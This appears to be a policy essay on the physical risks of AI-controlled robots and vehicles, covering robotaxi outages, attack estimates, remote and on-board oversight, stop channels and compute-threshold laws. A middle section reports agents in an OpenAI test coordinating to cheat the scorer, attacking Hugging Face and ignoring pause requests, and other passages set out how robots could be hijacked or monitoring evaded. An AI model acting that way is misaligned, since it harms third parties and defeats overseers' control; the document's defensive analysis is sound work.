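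Waymo's cars got through 7,000 dark traffic lights on the day of the blackout, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). But a car would sometimes request a remote check before moving when its software was uncertain, and the blackout produced more requests than Waymo could answer. Such requests are sensible for one car, but when hundreds of cars make them at once, the waiting cars block the streets.

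More than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, some of them in fast-moving traffic. The police blamed a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries, according to AP. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought a lost connection to Baidu's servers was a more likely cause than a fault in the cars' driving software (Wang, 2026, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*).

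Remote systems contributed to the stoppage in San Francisco and probably to the one in Wuhan, so more capable on-board AI might have kept the cars moving. A household robot that relied on a remote planner could fail the same way.

The channel that connects a fleet can also help contain a failure. During the blackout, Waymo told all its cars to pull over and park, and later sent them an update on how to handle power cuts, according to Smart Cities Dive.

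These failures support the mildest part of RAND's account, in which an attacker disables cars to cause traffic jams. That attack would not require AGI or robots with hands. To make robots hurt people deliberately, an attacker would have to keep them working and direct them.

### What bodies limit

Batteries limit how long an attack can last. The humanoid that Nvidia offers to university researchers as a reference design runs for about three hours on a charge, so at a walking pace of 1 metre a second it could travel at most about 11 kilometres. That is enough for a ten-minute surprise attack, but robots in the long "robot insurgency" that Vermeer and colleagues describe would need somewhere to recharge. According to The Rundown Robotics' *Figure's 24/7 humanoid staff*, Figure says its robots can already step onto a wireless charger and hand their task to another robot. However, they do this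 in Figure's own building, and during an insurgency people could try to cut the power to the chargers.

Numbers matter too. RAND's millions are mostly vehicles, drones and simpler machines. Unitree, one of the largest makers of legged robots, has reportedly shipped more than 37,000 humanoids and robot dogs in all, according to the investment firm Activant Capital. Only some of them would be useful to an attacker at any given moment:

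*robots that do harm = robots with the flaw × share switched on and reachable × share near a target × success rate*

Suppose a flaw affected all 37,000 robots, a quarter were switched on and reachable, a tenth of those were near a target, and half of those succeeded in harming it. That would be about 460 robots. These fractions are guesses, but they show how quickly the number falls. Scattered around the world, 460 robots could injure many people but could not seize a port.

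If a flaw affected 1.2 million robots, Bank of America's projection for humanoid shipments by 2030, the same fractions would give 15,000 robots. One flaw is unlikely to affect every manufacturer's robots, but the protection that comes from having few robots today will weaken as sales grow.

Robots that often fail at chores in unfamiliar homes would also fail at many harmful tasks there. But reliability matters less to an attacker than to a homeowner, because an attacker with hundreds of robots might be satisfied if half of them failed. GPT-6 Astra already succeeded more than half the time in the RoboHarm tests, though with fixed arms rather than mobile robots.

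Some robots lack the strength or access needed for other attacks. A robot with weak motors can't break down a door, and one behind a factory barrier may never meet a member of the public. People can also knock a humanoid over or shut it in a room. Many of today's humanoids are in laboratories and pilot projects, with trained staff close by.

In RAND's port example, somebody would have to obtain and load the explosives as well as hijack the software. The example also relies heavily on trucks, trains and drones, which can carry far more or travel far faster than a humanoid. Humanoids would be useful for their hands, which could open doors, work controls and load vehicles that other robots drive.

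### Does the AI have to be on board?

An attacker could direct robots in several ways, and most of them do not require an AGI inside the robot.

| What directs the robots | Connection needed during the attack | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| People steering from a distance | Constant | Roughly one operator per robot |
| Movements programmed in advance | None | The robot can't adapt if something is in the way |
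| A large AI model in a data centre | Frequent | Delay, and defenders can cut the connection |
| Today's on-board models | None after the instruction | Often fail at long or unfamiliar tasks |
| AGI on board | None after the instruction | Does not exist |

The most important alternative to running general-purpose AI on board is to use a remote model. GPT-6.2 Astra's results with a simulated humanoid show that this approach can already work for some tasks. A capable enough remote AI could plan an attack for thousands of robots and leave the movements to the small models they already carry.

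A state could afford to try turning many robots to harm at once. Each attempt at Robocurve's bottle task cost $12.72, so at that rate one attempt by each of 10,000 robots would cost about $127,000. The company running the model might notice and cut off access, but an attacker could avoid that by using an open-weight model on private servers.

Defenders could interrupt a remotely directed attack by blocking the attacker's servers or shutting down local networks, which would cut the robots off from their planner. Robots with AGI on board could continue without that connection and adjust to whatever the defenders did. Vermeer and colleagues argue that a robot without enough computing power for a large AGI model is probably less useful to an adversary, and one of the policies they outline would ban AGI from robot controllers. Such a ban would remove the kind of attack that is hardest to interrupt,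 but it would not prevent attacks by remote AI.

The phrase "one software update away" also needs qualifying, because an update can't add memory. Robots with a Jetson T5000's 128 GB might one day receive a very capable model, but those with 16 GB could hold only a much smaller one. Downloading a 63 GB model would also take nearly three hours on a home connection of 50 megabits a second. An attacker sending such a model to a whole fleet would risk detection, although a malicious file might pass for a normal update.

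### Could an AI take over the robots itself?

A misaligned AI might hack robots from a data centre, or it might be the model a manufacturer has already installed in them. There is no known case of either. The closest evidence that AI agents can act together without being told to comes from an incident at OpenAI that involved no robots.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models under reduced safeguards. It meant the agents, separate running copies of the models, to work alone on their own tasks. Instead, about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what outside researchers found in the agents' records. The most common reason for joining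 the attack was to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scorer.

A group of AI agents broke into another company's systems without any person directing them, an incident that OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls a "warning shot". The agents divided up the work, and some dropped their own tasks to help the group. The break-in succeeded even though the group was disorganised, with agents getting in each other's way and ignoring requests to pause.

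That weakens one objection to RAND's scenario, that separate AI agents would need a human commander to act together. It also makes it more plausible that an AI could hack into robots on its own, since the agents found and exploited security flaws that nobody had pointed out to them.

Much of the incident would not carry over to robots. The agents wanted a better test result, and nothing in the investigation suggests that they wanted to hurt anyone. They could repeat an attack many times and lose little by failing, whereas a robot that falls down the stairs may be too damaged to try again. The agents behind most of the activity also used extremely large amounts of reasoning. A model running on a robot's computer, at perhaps 20 or 30 tokens a second, would take far longer to do that much reasoning.

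OpenAI's monitoring caught the activity on 19 July, 11 days after the agents had set up the message board again, whereas people would notice within seconds if a humanoid attacked someone. They might not notice the preparation, though, because an AI could gain access to robots entirely in software.

### Reasons for doubt

RAND's paper is more cautious than its title. Vermeer and colleagues write that the benefits of robots will probably outweigh the risks in most contexts, and they think existing security practices for computer-controlled machines could reduce the risks if people applied them properly. They accept that experts disagree about when AGI will arrive, and describe what could happen without estimating how likely it is.

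A sceptic can add that the catastrophe requires many things to happen together. Someone would have to build AGI and fit it into robots, manufacturers would have to sell very large numbers of them, and an attacker would have to get past several companies' security and act before anyone responded. If these conditions were independent, each would make the catastrophe much less likely.

These factors are not fully independent, because AGI would affect several of them at once. It could make robots more useful, which would raise sales, and it could help an attacker find flaws and coordinate the machines. It could also help defenders. Perlo and colleagues consider AGI's overall effect on robots uncertain, since it might both speed up their spread and make stronger safety measures possible.

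An attacker with an AGI might have easier targets than robots, such as a power grid or a payment system, and shutting one down could disrupt a country. Robots would be most useful to an attacker who wanted to physically reach a particular person, or to an AI that needed physical work done after people had stopped cooperating with it.

The smaller harms in RAND's table depend on far fewer conditions. A stalker needs access to only one robot with a camera, and the DJI flaw exposed thousands of them. Perlo and colleagues treat deliberate physical harm by robots already on sale as an immediate risk that does not depend on AGI.

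## What can be monitored or stopped once the model runs on the robot?

A developer that runs a robot's model in its own data centre can check every request, correct the model for all users at once and close the account of anyone who misuses it. If the model runs on board, the developer can do these things only through a network connection, and it cannot monitor a robot that is offline. Stopping a robot that is already moving depends less on where the model runs, because every robot needs a way to stop when the connection fails.

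### Cloud and on-board oversight compared

The table compares a cloud model, an on-board model on an offline robot, and an open-weight model that the owner has altered. A robot with an on-board model and a working connection falls between the first two.

| Function | Model in the developer's cloud | Model on board, robot offline | Open-weight model altered by the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering requests | Developer screens every request | Only a filter that fits on the robot | Owner can remove the filter |
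| Noticing misuse across users | Developer can compare accounts | Nobody sees more than one robot | Nobody sees more than one robot |
| Correcting a fault | One change on the server | Somebody has to update each robot | Owner decides |
| Withdrawing a model | Developer switches it off | Copies keep working | Copies keep working and can spread |
| Suspending a user | Developer closes the account | Only if the licence expires by itself | Owner can remove the expiry check |
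| Keeping records | On the developer's servers | On the robot | Owner can turn recording off |
| Stopping the machine | Remote command or a button | Button | Button, unless the owner disconnects it |

A developer who runs a model in the cloud can have a second model check each request, and can update that second model the same day someone discovers a new way to disguise a harmful request. On a robot, the second model has to share limited memory and bandwidth with the main one. Google DeepMind's On-Device 2 outputs only motor commands, so it can't produce offensive text, but it also can't reply that a request is dangerous. A separate reasoning model has to give that reply, and Google's is an online service.

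The owner can add restrictions, such as a password for using the stove. A bystander usually doesn't know what instructions the robot has received. A regulator can test the filter before the robot goes on sale, but afterwards needs access to a robot to see whether the filter still works.

A developer that sees all requests can notice when forty accounts send the same disguised wording in a week. It still has to look for such patterns, and OpenAI was slow to notice them among its own agents. If forty offline robots received the same request, police or a regulator would have to work out the pattern from complaints.

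Accidents are also harder to notice. Suppose a software fault makes a humanoid fall once in 10,000 hours of use. An owner who uses the robot for two hours a day would see such a fall about once in 14 years and would probably assume the robot had tripped on something. A developer that received reports from 1,000 of these robots would see about one every five days.

Because a developer can't withdraw a model from an offline robot, it has to be careful about who gets a copy. Google gives On-Device 2 only to selected testers. A developer can also issue a licence that expires unless the robot contacts a server every so often, say every 30 days. The developer could then suspend a user or retire a model within a month, but a farm robot without network access would stop working too. A regulator can order the developer to cut off a user or a model, but how well the order works depends on the developer's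 own controls.

Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can train it to stop refusing requests. But a manufacturer can install such a model on a locked computer that accepts only the manufacturer's software. The robot's owner could then still download and alter a copy, but could not load it onto the robot. A user can run an altered model on a private server and steer a robot from there, in which case it is also a cloud model, but one that no developer is monitoring.

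### The precedent of driverless cars

Driverless taxis show what a company can do when a robot carries its driving software on board and stays in contact with its operator. Waymo has about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), or one for every 43. The workers advise the cars but do not steer them. Only a response team based in the United States can move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

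*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, compares seven self-driving car companies and gives average one-way delays of 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. Waymo reported 250 milliseconds for its workers in the Philippines. A car moving at 30 metres a second travels 7.5 metres in that time. The companies said their cars would ignore dangerous advice from remote workers, but the National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from one. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their workers intervene, so their experience can't show how many workers a fleet of humanoids would need.

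In the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's remote workers fell behind because of checks that the company had introduced early in its deployment and was revising for a larger fleet, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the blackout also knocked out mobile networks. Some stalled cars blocked one another, and Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that workers may have to free such cars in a particular order. That is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

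Baidu's cars in Wuhan stopped in place because they had lost their cloud connection, according to the Chinese news report *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (凤凰网科技, 2026). Wang reported that a passenger stranded on an elevated road spent nearly two hours on a 20-minute journey, and videos showed other vehicles hitting stopped cars from behind. China suspended Baidu's service and barred other operators from expanding their fleets during the investigation, according to Smy's *China suspends robotaxi permits after mass outage*.

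Waymo's response after its cars entered closed freeway lanes shows how well a company can pause and repair a fleet. In April 2026 six of its cars drove past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix, and on 18 May seven drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving both times. Between 16 and 29 June it sent new software to all 3,871 affected cars, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. Waymo owned every car, so it had no other owners to notify.

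The update reached all the cars but did not solve the problem. Another 11 entered closed freeway lanes from 1 October onward, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It cited three cars that had driven into a construction zone on 5 November and one that had tried to get past highway patrol vehicles the next day.

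Waymo suspended freeway rides the same day in every market where it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Kelety (2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). It continued freeway tests with people behind the wheel. On 19 November it filed two recalls. One concerned the closed lanes, and Waymo was still working on the fix for that one, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Rivers (2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*) puts the number of recalled cars at 4,488, Waymo's entire driverless fleet.

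Waymo had also tried a narrower restriction first. Infobae reports that three of the 11 entries came on 9 November, three days after the company limited where its cars could drive to keep them away from closures. That date doesn't match the DMV's account of the three cars, but the DMV also said that the November incidents followed an earlier restriction and corrective actions, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

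Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed lanes, and the full pause kept its driverless cars away from those lanes. A connection lets a developer deliver a correction quickly, but the developer still has to find one that works. A lasting repair was harder to find here, as it was with school buses. When Waymo filed a recall in December 2025 over cars that drove past stopped school buses, all the affected cars already had new software, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Yet most of the violations regulators are now examining happened after Waymo said it had deployed that fix, The Straits Times reports.

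Until a maker fixes a fault, it can restrict what its machines do. While Waymo worked on a fix for how its cars handle flooded roads, it tightened its weather limits and updated the cars' maps, according to NHTSA. The maker of a humanoid robot could similarly disable stair climbing until it had fixed a fault.

California also lets first responders, local officials and the DMV intervene. Under rules the state adopted in April 2026, companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and give them access to a manual override. When local officials close off an emergency area, companies have two minutes to direct their cars out of it. The California DMV can limit a fleet's size, location or speed, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Cars must also have a two-way voice link and a visible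 sign that the automated system is on, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

Most of these powers work only if the company can communicate with its robots remotely. An offline household robot could have the override and the visible sign but could not receive an order to leave an area. A company that sells humanoids would also have to deal with thousands of owners, some of whom might refuse a pause or an update. A company that rents them out would be closer to Waymo's position.

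### What a connection costs

The connection that lets a developer pause a fleet can also let an attacker in, as the flaw in DJI's servers showed. An attacker who gained access to a fleet-wide stop command could halt every robot without understanding the AI.

A connected robot can also send out a great deal of private information. Perlo and colleagues point out that a robot can follow people into places that a fixed camera or microphone doesn't cover. Its recordings may help train future models without the consent of the people recorded, including visitors. Someone in a company or government with access to the data could track a person around the clock.

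An offline robot's video stays in the house unless somebody steals the robot. Attackers also cannot reach the robot through the developer's servers, though one nearby might still get in over a short-range wireless link. Any flaw that researchers find after the sale remains until someone installs a fix.

A robot could instead connect for ten minutes each night to download corrections and send fault codes but not video. The developer could deliver a correction within a day, but nobody could use the connection to stop the robot between sessions. The short connection would also give outsiders less time to attack, although ten minutes might be enough for someone who had already taken over the developer's servers.

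### The conflict in RAND's list

Vermeer and colleagues' example policies for mobile robots include a ban on wireless reception, to prevent anyone from hijacking a robot while it works. Other policies on the list would require an encrypted wireless link through which authorised people could take control. Robots would also need receivers for signals that warn them away from places such as oil refineries or order a safe shutdown. A robot that fully complied with the ban could not receive any of these signals, so nobody could stop it remotely.

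To address this, the list exempts a dedicated, encrypted channel to an authorised controller. Such a channel could be much safer than an ordinary internet connection if it accepted very few commands. It might have its own radio and a small processor that recognises only "stop" and "go to a safe place" and can't change the AI's software. An attacker who broke into that channel could halt the robot but not make it attack anyone.

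Vermeer and colleagues also want people to be able to use the channel like air traffic control, directing robots away from hazards even when someone has hijacked them. The channel would have to overrule the robot's main computer, so anyone who stole the keys could steer robots towards people.

The warning signals are harder to secure, because robots of every make have to recognise them. A robot needs to verify who sent a signal, which encryption alone does not ensure. Otherwise a burglar could build a transmitter that sends a security robot away. Digital signatures would let robots recognise authorised transmitters. But an attacker could still record a genuine signal at a refinery and replay it outside a hospital, unless the signed message included the time and place of transmission.

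An attacker can also jam a radio channel. If robots stop whenever they lose the signal, jamming could disable a whole fleet, much as the lost connection did in Wuhan. If they keep running, jamming blocks the override. A robot lawnmower can stop as soon as it loses the signal, but a robot lifting a patient has to put the person down first.

Software updates rarely need to arrive within seconds, so they can use a cable. Vermeer and colleagues would allow them only while a robot is at rest and wired to an authorised charging station. This would prevent an update from causing a fault mid-task and make it harder to install malicious software. A humanoid has to recharge often, so urgent corrections would not have to wait long. Figure's wireless charger would also need a cable for updates.

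A robot maker could therefore send an urgent stop command by radio and deliver the repair as a software update by cable at the charging station. But the station would probably get the update over the internet, so the robot itself needs to check the file.

### What can stay on the robot

A digital signature lets the robot check without a connection that nobody has changed its software. The manufacturer computes a short fingerprint of the software and signs it with a secret key. A protected chip in the robot verifies the signature with a matching public key, and the robot runs the software only if the check passes. This catches altered models and malicious files from a compromised charging station. The robot also has to reject older versions with known flaws, because their signatures are still valid.

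Signing doesn't catch a malicious update signed with a stolen key, or a faulty one that the manufacturer approved, such as one that fails to fix a problem. It also doesn't stop a user from disguising a harmful request, since the request doesn't change the software. If the manufacturer goes out of business, owners may be unable to install fixes written by others.

A stop circuit connects a button to the robot's motors, or to their safety controller, without passing through the AI's computer. It can therefore protect people even if the AI makes a mistake, crashes or comes under an attacker's control. A humanoid may fall when it is stopped, so its stop circuit also has to guard against that.

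In early 2026, staff at a restaurant in Cupertino, California, struggled to stop a dancing humanoid robot that was knocking dishes off a table. One employee held it from behind while trying to open its control app, and two others helped while dodging its arms, according to VnExpress' *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware*. An employee said someone had accidentally started a more vigorous dance. The restaurant said staff had moved the robot closer to diners at a customer's request, according to TechCentral.ie's *The robot didn’t go rogue*. TechCentral.ie could not determine whether the robot had an emergency stop.

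An app is a poor substitute for a stop button, because a bystander would need the right phone and perhaps a password. A button on the robot's back can be hard to reach while its arms are swinging, so a second one on the wall or on a remote control would help. No button helps if nobody is in the room or if people don't recognise the danger. Vermeer and colleagues propose a beacon that announces a robot's location and status, but an attacker could make it falsely report a normal status unless a separate circuit controlled it.

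Speed and force limits in hardware work even when nobody is there. Small motors, or a circuit that limits motor current, can cap a joint's strength whatever the software commands. Vermeer and colleagues suggest slower housekeeping robots, and care robots with a limited grip so that they don't pinch people while lifting them. But supporting a 70-kilogram person takes nearly 700 newtons, so the arms would have to be much stronger than the fingers.

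These limits reduce the harm from a blow or a tight grip, whether an accident or an attacker causes it, but they don't stop a robot from slowly turning on a gas tap. Vermeer and colleagues also advise makers to leave out sensors and limbs that a robot's job doesn't require. A vacuum cleaner that finds its way without a camera, for example, can't film a bedroom.

An event recorder can help investigators work out what happened, but it doesn't prevent anything at the time. It could store the robot's instructions, sensor readings, movements and software version. A separate chip can help reveal tampering by adding to each entry a code that depends on the previous entry, so that changing or deleting an entry breaks the sequence. The owner could still destroy the whole recorder.

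Privacy is a greater difficulty than storage, since an hour of video at 5 megabits a second takes up only 2.25 GB. A recorder could overwrite its video every few minutes and save it only after a fall, a collision or an emergency stop. That would protect the household's privacy, but it would lose the video of the robot turning the gas tap, because that movement would not trigger a save.

An owner with tools and time can defeat most of these protections. Replacing the robot's computer removes the signature check, and perhaps the recorder, and lets the owner load an altered open-weight model. Weak motors are harder to get around because the owner would have to replace them joint by joint.

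## Do laws aimed at the largest AI models reach small ones?

Laws aimed at the largest AI models mostly don't reach small ones. The American state laws on advanced AI apply only to models trained with a very large amount of computation, and a model small enough to fit in a robot may be trained with less than a hundredth of that amount. The European Union's AI Act does reach many small models, but it mainly requires their developers to document them and respect copyright, which they can do without testing what the models do in a robot.

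### Why lawmakers count operations

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. Developers can estimate it from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run before training starts, when the model's abilities can't yet be tested. A law with a high compute threshold exempts universities and small companies, which can't afford to cross it.

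The American threshold is 10²⁶ operations. It matches the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but three states have since adopted the same threshold. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes their laws as sharing one regulatory template.

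| Law | Training compute | Revenue test | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Above 10²³ (guidance) | None | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Above 10²⁵ (presumption) | None | August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ | Over $500 million a year for the main duties | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Above 10²⁶ | Over $500 million a year for the main duties | January 2027 |
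| Illinois, SB 315 | Above 10²⁶ | Over $500 million a year for the main duties | January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 |

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model by the range of tasks it can perform. The 10²³ figure comes from guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, under which it also matters whether the model can generate language, or images or video from text. A VLA that outputs only motor commands, such as Google's On-Device 2, would probably not meet that criterion however much compute was used to train it, but the reasoning model that directs it probably would.

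Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer that releases its model under a free and open-source licence is largely exempt from the documentation duties. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

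The American laws set a fixed threshold, but the EU's allows exceptions. A developer whose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations can argue that it does not pose a systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing one, taking into account its benchmark results and how many people use it.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires anyone who trains a model above the threshold to publish basic information about it and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and pay for an independent audit each year. No earlier US law required such audits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

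The revenue test counts a company's affiliates, so a robot maker controlled by a large carmaker, such as Hyundai's Boston Dynamics, could easily meet it. The compute test, however, excludes most robot makers.

The Illinois law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident would have to contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A hijacked fleet of robots might meet that threshold, but an accident like a humanoid falling on a child would not.

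### An 8-billion-parameter model

Engineers estimate the training compute of a language model with a simple formula:

*training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

For each training token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or about 7 × 10²³ FLOP.

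The model's training compute is seven times the EU's guideline for a general-purpose model, but only about 1/14 of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and 1/140 of the American threshold. To reach the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the developer would have to train the same model on roughly 2,000 trillion tokens.

Larger models can also fit in the 128 GB of a Jetson T5000. The table gives the formula's results for several of them, again with 15 trillion training tokens.

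| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 8 billion parameters | 7 × 10²³ | No | No |
| Mixture-of-experts, 120 billion, using 5 billion per token | 5 × 10²³ | No | No |
| Dense, 125 billion | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Just | No |
| Dense, 250 billion | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |

The mixture-of-experts model is 15 times the size of the smallest model but takes less compute to train, because training, like running, uses only some of its parameters for each token. The designs best suited to a robot's slow memory therefore also stay furthest below the thresholds. Even the dense model with 250 billion parameters would have to be trained on about 67 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold.

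### If a frontier model taught it

If the 8-billion-parameter model learned from a much larger one through distillation, it could have some of the larger model's abilities, but its own training would still take about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. The Illinois law counts the compute used for the original training run and for any later changes to "a preceding foundation model". A distilled model is usually a separate network, so the larger model's training compute would probably not count.

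Quantisation compresses an existing network rather than creating a separate one, so a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations should remain a frontier model after someone quantises it to fit in a robot.

The AI Act goes somewhat further on distillation. Its introductory recitals count the computation used to generate synthetic training data towards a model's total, which would include the answers that a larger model writes for a smaller one. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a dense model with a trillion parameters would add 2 × 10²² FLOP by writing 10 billion tokens of worked answers, about 3 per cent of the small model's total. Writing all 15 trillion training tokens would add 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and take the small model over the systemic-risk threshold. A developer that uses the larger model only for a final round of training, as DeepSeek did with R1, would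 stay well below the threshold.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. The state later amended the act to follow the template that California and Illinois use, whose laws have no such clause.

Even the original clause might not have covered a robot's model. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, training the 8-billion-parameter model would take about 500,000 chip-hours and cost $1 million.

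Distillation can help a developer substantially. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American developers, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans so closely. Distillation accounts for only part of that difference, because the estimate also includes other ways of following, such as copying published techniques and training on the same specialised data.

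### When a robot maker changes someone else's model

In Europe, when a robot maker further trains another company's general-purpose model, the original developer normally remains the model's provider and is therefore responsible for its documentation. Under the Commission's guidelines, the robot maker also becomes a provider if its additional training uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

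A third of the compute used to train the 8-billion-parameter model is about 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, enough to train it on another 5 trillion tokens. A robot maker that trained it on 100 billion tokens of its own recordings would use less than 1 per cent of the original compute. That could be enough to teach the model to handle knives, but the robot maker would not become the model's provider. If it did exceed the one-third threshold, its duties as a model provider would cover only its changes.

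The guidelines make an exception for a developer that clearly excludes the EU from its model's distribution. A robot maker that puts such a model in a product and sells it in the EU counts as the model's provider. This could apply to open-weight models whose licences rule out use in the EU. A robot maker that is not the model's provider can still be responsible for the finished machine under the AI Act's separate rules for high-risk products.

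Illinois's law is less clear about fine-tuning. Suppose a robot maker uses 10²² FLOP to fine-tune an open-weight model that took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The law counts both the original training run and later fine-tuning, and the total is above its threshold. But it defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a model using computing power above that threshold, and the robot maker used only a tiny part of the total. A court could reasonably decide either way on whether the robot maker is a frontier developer. The uncertainty affects few robots at present, since a model trained with that much compute is likely to be too large to run on them.

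### Frontier models below the line

Lawmakers might accept a gap for small models if the law reliably covered the large models that teach them, but a disclosure by Anthropic in December 2026 cast doubt on that coverage. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Many used considerably fewer. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) pointed out that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

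Kaplan attributes recent gains more to better training methods than to additional compute. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10²⁶ operations, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A law that counts the operations used to train one model leaves out much of that work.

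The word "most" allows for exceptions. In a reply to backslashN, the forum user Vladimir Nesov argued that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. He guessed that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ and that newer methods are about three times as efficient. If so, a model of the same ability would now take about 10²⁶ operations and could soon fall below the threshold. Anthropic has not published the figures needed to check this.

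The disclosure weakens the case for relying on a fixed threshold, even if Nesov is right about the largest models. A company could distil a robot's model from a Claude-like system that was also below 10²⁶, and the American laws would then apply to neither. The number of models above the threshold may still grow. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, up from a handful now. However, those projections don't show how many equally capable models will be below the threshold.

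Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. A lower threshold alone might not have brought the incident within them, because three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in the Illinois law require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the fourth requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

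### The case for keeping a threshold

Defenders of compute thresholds see them as a first filter. Regulators have limited staff, and a threshold lets them focus on a few developers before anyone has a reliable test of what the models can do. Missing a model, they argue, is a serious problem only if no other rule covers it, and a legislature can lower the threshold.

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for companies that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year and might later add a threshold based on capabilities. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because he believes Anthropic trains models more efficiently. That makes the proposal look less self-serving, although his claim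 is hard to check because rivals keep their training figures secret.

Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would still leave it 14 times higher than the compute used to train the 8-billion-parameter model. A law that used compute alone to cover this model would also cover many models from universities and small companies. The EU can accept that at its 10²³ threshold because the duties at that level are light. Requiring all those developers to pay for an annual audit would be much harder to justify.

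Duties that apply to a developer as a whole could close part of the gap. Under Anthropic's proposal, a covered company's risk reports would include all the models it serves externally, not only those above 10²⁵. Thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2* describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, as reserving its full licensing scheme for companies with very large revenues and AI spending. Under such rules, a company such as Google could have to account for a small robot model as well as its largest ones.

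The Illinois law requires risk frameworks and transparency reports only for frontier models. It encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models but doesn't require them to. Duties on large developers also wouldn't apply to a robot start-up that uses a small open-weight model and has never trained a large one. Anthropic's proposal covers the risks of biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research, so a company could comply fully without checking whether its model would make a robot put a screwdriver in a toaster.

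### Measuring something else

A law could regulate models by what they can do. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss is an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit.

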